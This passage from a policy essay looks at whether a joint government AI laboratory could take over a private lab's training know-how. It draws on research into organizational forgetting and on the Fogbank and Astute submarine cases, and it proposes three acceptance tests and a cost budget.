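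Companies that buy start-ups commonly vest stock over three or four years, but the evidence for phased vesting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Kim found delayed departures among high earners, which fits the idea that vesting postpones leaving, but he had no contracts to check this against. Vesting may also only postpone departures, not prevent them. A two-year delay would still be worth paying for if the laboratory had each expert teach at least one other person during that time, and paid part of the money only once the learner had done the work alone.

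Payment dates matter as well as amounts. If all three people who know a function receive their last large payment on the same day, they all become free to leave at once. The laboratory could instead pay in small monthly amounts and end people's schedules at different times, at about the same total cost.

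## Testing whether the capability has arrived

A joint laboratory could keep most of a private lab's engineers and still be unable to train the next model. If nobody tests for this first, the member governments will find out during a training run that costs billions. The testing can't take years, because organizations lose skills they stop using.

### How fast organizations forget

Economists who study factories treat experience as a stock that grows with everything the factory makes and shrinks a little each month:

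experience this month = λ × experience last month + this month's output

The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the fraction that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing fades.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted this model to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75, which means experience faded quickly. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated λ at about 0.96 for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Without work, half the experience is lost in about 2.4 months at 0.75 and about 17 months at 0.96.

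| Months without work | Experience left if λ is 0.96 | Experience left if λ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 42% |
| 6 | 78% | 18% |
| 12 | 61% | 3% |
| 24 | 38% | 0.1% |

On a typical learning curve, each doubling of experience cuts the labor per unit by a fifth, so losing half the experience raises it by a quarter. A year's stoppage would then raise the labor per unit by about 17% at the higher retention rate (λ) and triple it at the lower one.

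The shipyard figure is probably too pessimistic. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting at the same yards. The model also may not measure forgetting at all. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, examined production costs before and after a strike to learn whether people forget or whether stopping and restarting a factory is disruptive in itself. Supervisors and managers keep working on the line during a strike, so some of the company's people stay in practice.

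For an AI lab, a retention rate of 0.96 seems the better guess, though it comes from airliner assembly. Code doesn't degrade, and a lab that keeps its records should lose know-how more slowly than a shipyard. But even perfectly preserved know-how goes out of date. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the L-1011 carried over only partly to another, which is a reason to test a laboratory on a new AI model as well as an old one.

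### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. Government plants made it in the 1980s, then dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

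The NNSA saw the danger and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. In the meantime it would practice on a small surviving pilot plant and develop a substitute material in case it could not make the original. But the new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. The NNSA had dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a wrong assumption.

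In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. Its emergency effort failed, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready.

Los Alamos explained the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). The original raw material contained an impurity that the finished Fogbank needed, and modern cleaning removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s didn't know the impurity mattered, so even complete records and interviews would probably have missed it. The NNSA found the problem only by making the material and testing the result.

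Lost know-how was only part of the problem. GAO noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the program was delayed, so a realistic schedule might have allowed enough time to deal with the trouble. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA called its difficulties normal for a new production line and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

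### Astute and the American engineers

Britain let 11 years pass between designing its Vanguard submarines and designing the Astute class, the next submarines built at the Barrow shipyard. RAND, an American research institute, studied the results for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. Employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard designed surface ships in the meantime, which kept some engineers employed but gave them no practice on submarines. The ministry had also cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four and handed authority over the design to the contractor.

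The contract, signed in March 1997, paid the company for countable things such as the volume of pipe it had installed. The yard therefore installed pipe before the design was finished, and later had to rip out work. A joint laboratory that paid its teachers by the number of documents delivered or training sessions held could have a similar problem.

By August 2002 the program was more than three years late. In 2003 the ministry asked for help from Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy. About 100 of its designers and managers took part, a dozen or so at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways to build hull sections. One Electric Boat employee eventually ran the whole project at Barrow. The ministry and the contractor signed an amended contract on 17 December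 2003 (Hansard, 2003).

The yard launched HMS Astute in June 2007, and the Royal Navy commissioned her in August 2010. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late. Some of the overrun and delay had causes other than lost skill. People RAND interviewed thought the original price had been "too good to be true," and the shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years.

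Companies and trade unions told the House of Commons Defence Committee, in evidence for *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*, that Britain had rebuilt its submarine industry after the gap only with Electric Boat's help. Rolls-Royce said that, for some parts of the reactor plant, only two or three people in the country still had the necessary skills. The procurement minister, Lord Drayson, said it was "not realistic" to pause and then regenerate the capability. The companies wanted steady orders, so they had reason to make gaps sound dangerous, but the Astute submarines were in fact delayed.

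Britain could recover because the American firm Electric Boat was still designing submarines. A joint laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would have no comparable source of help unless it kept a private lab running as a backup.

### An acceptance procedure

There is no standard test of whether an AI lab's know-how has moved. The procedure proposed here has three tests, and the private lab keeps working until the joint laboratory passes them all. The thresholds are suggestions, based on published accounts where they exist. Independent examiners should run the tests, since the private lab, the joint laboratory and the member governments all have a stake in the result.

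#### Reproduce a known training run

The joint laboratory retrains one of the private lab's existing models, using the same recipe. The examiners keep the original results sealed so that the joint laboratory's engineers can't adjust the run to match them.

Retraining an older model is the easiest of the three tests. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had helped lead GPT-4.5's training, guessed five to ten people, compared with the hundreds who had worked on GPT-4.5. Once a lab has built its solutions into its code, a few people can repeat an old success, so passing this test shows mainly that the code and instructions have arrived.

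The tolerance can be fairly tight. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and found that the runs were generally very consistent, with a few outliers. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model, but the result suggests that the 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies comes mostly from differences between recipes.

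A reasonable pass mark would be a score within two percentage points of the original. For a model that scores 60%, losing two points is equivalent to wasting between a fifth and a third of the compute, according to the slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated. The examiners should also check how much of the time the cluster does useful work. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more than 90% useful time on about 16,000 processors, despite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Automated systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. A new team might aim for 85%.

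The laboratory should first try to reproduce a public model. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. It estimated that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost $2.75 million. If the laboratory can reproduce Olmo but not the private lab's model, the private lab probably left something out of the handover.

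#### Diagnose a broken run

Next, the examiners plant faults in several medium-sized runs and ask the laboratory's engineers what is wrong. The examiners might repeat a block of data, change a setting halfway through, or make one processor return slightly wrong answers.

Real faults are often misleading. During GPT-4.5's training, OpenAI's engineers investigated several errors that seemed separate but all came from one rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers. Sometimes nobody finds a clean solution. In 2025, the error of a 32-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly while Stanford's open Marin project was training it. After several fixes failed, the engineers changed the model's design partway through the run.

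The examiners can set a fair time limit by giving the same faults to the private lab's own engineers. The joint laboratory could pass by finding three-quarters of the faults those engineers find, in no more than twice the time. Some runs should contain no planted fault, because stopping a healthy run is nearly as expensive as missing a fault.

#### Train a new model without help

For the third test, the laboratory designs and trains a model that the private lab has never built. The private lab separately trains its own version with the same brief and the same compute. Its engineers stay available to answer the laboratory's questions, but the examiners log each one. A few questions needn't mean the laboratory has failed, and the log shows what the earlier teaching missed.

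Comparing one model from each side wouldn't be enough, because the spread within companies does apply here. Suppose, as before, that this spread is pure chance and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory that had become three times less efficient than the private lab would still match the private lab's typical model 22% of the time. If the examiners averaged four models, it would do so about 6% of the time. The four can be small, but the laboratory should also train one at about a tenth of full size, since Afrigen's quick success at laboratory scale was a poor guide to how long the plant would take.

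| Test | What failure looks like | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known run | The error curve differs from the start | A setting, data filter or software version that nobody recorded |
| Known run | The curve matches for weeks, then jumps | A correction that engineers made by hand during the original run |
| Known run | The model is right but takes far too long | Cluster operations |
| Broken run | The team notices the fault late | A sense of what a normal run looks like |
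| Broken run | The team can't find the cause | Records of failed runs, or people who remember them |
| Broken run | The team finds the cause but nobody stops the run | Team routines, especially who has the authority |
| New model | Small models are good and the larger one is poor | Experience of what changes with size |
| New model | Models are poor at every size | Judgment about which ideas deserve the chips |

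The case in the second row happens in practice. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that Meta restarted a large training run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the error rose sharply, the engineers lowered a setting called the learning rate and went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Someone who had only the original settings would not know when to do this.

The judgment missing in the last row is the hardest to supply because no document contains it. The joint laboratory would need the private lab's research leaders, or a long period of working beside them.

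#### Keep the private lab working

Until the joint laboratory passes the test, the private lab should keep its staff, its chips and its legal permission to train. This will give it a reason to teach slowly, so payment by result matters even more. Governments will be tempted to lower the pass mark when a deadline arrives. They could instead agree in advance that, if the joint laboratory misses the deadline, they will pay for more teaching or bring in a second private lab.

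The tests would be expensive, though much cheaper than a failed transfer. At the Oxford memo's $2.8 billion for a leading run, a run with 1% of the compute costs about $28 million and one with 10% about $280 million. The budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three reruns at 1% and one at 10% | $364 million |
| Ten runs for planted faults, each half of a 1% run | $140 million |
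| Four new models at 1% for each side, and one at 10% for the laboratory | $504 million |
| Total | About $1 billion |

That is more than a third of the cost of a leading run, excluding salaries and the cost of keeping the private lab open. The laboratory would still have to lead its first full-size run, because only that run can really test whether it can handle the problems that appear at that scale. The private lab's engineers should stay on to watch it.

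Nine to 12 months seems realistic for the three tests. Small runs take days on a large cluster, so most of the time would go on preparing them and understanding the results. Bio-Manguinhos, an experienced manufacturer with a willing teacher, needed eight and a half months after signing its contract. The laboratory's first full-size run might add another six months. Since training methods become outdated quickly, the laboratory should reproduce a model from the previous generation and use the private lab's current methods for the new model.

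### What a training pause would do

A pause of the kind MacAskill wants, if it covered every developer, would help the transfer by keeping the private labs' recipes from going out of date while the laboratory learned them. But the engineers who were supposed to teach the recipes would get out of practice.

Under the 0.96 estimate, a three-month pause would erase about 12% of accumulated experience but raise the labor needed for the next run by only 4%. A two-year pause would leave 38% of the experience. After the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* proposes, less than a hundredth of 1% would remain, and any new project would have to start from the files.

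Recovery takes longer than the pause. A lab that worked steadily, stopped for a year and then resumed at its old pace would need about 33 months to get back to 90% of its usual experience. This assumes that people relearn no faster than they first learned. That is probably too pessimistic for a lab with good records, but Fogbank and the Astute are reasons not to dismiss it. People also leave during a pause, and at the rates seen in takeovers and relocations, those departures could do more damage than forgetting.

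The US Navy faced a similar choice in 2007, when, for the first time, it had no new submarine to design. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, estimated that keeping a core of designers would cost less than letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it. The cheapest core was about 800 people at Electric Boat and 1,050 at the other yard, Newport News. The designers could improve the existing class or draw up submarines that nobody would build, though Schank and colleagues doubted that such work would keep their skills as sharp as designing a new class would.

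Unlike submarine designers, an AI lab can repeat an old project exactly. During a pause, it could retrain an existing model at full size, which would exercise nearly every skill except the judgment needed for a new model, without producing anything more capable than models that already exist. But this would cost as much as the original run, and inspectors would have to check that it really was a repeat. Engineers might also discover better methods, which a government that wanted a complete halt would dislike. Broken-run drills at 1% scale would be cheaper and easier to inspect, but like Barrow's surface ships, they would leave a gap in practice, in this case the largest runs.

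If a pause began before the laboratory had led a full-size run, the first run afterward would be carried out by people with no experience of one, taught by people who had not done one recently. Governments could avoid this by delaying the pause until the laboratory has led such a run, or by exempting one supervised rerun of an existing model.
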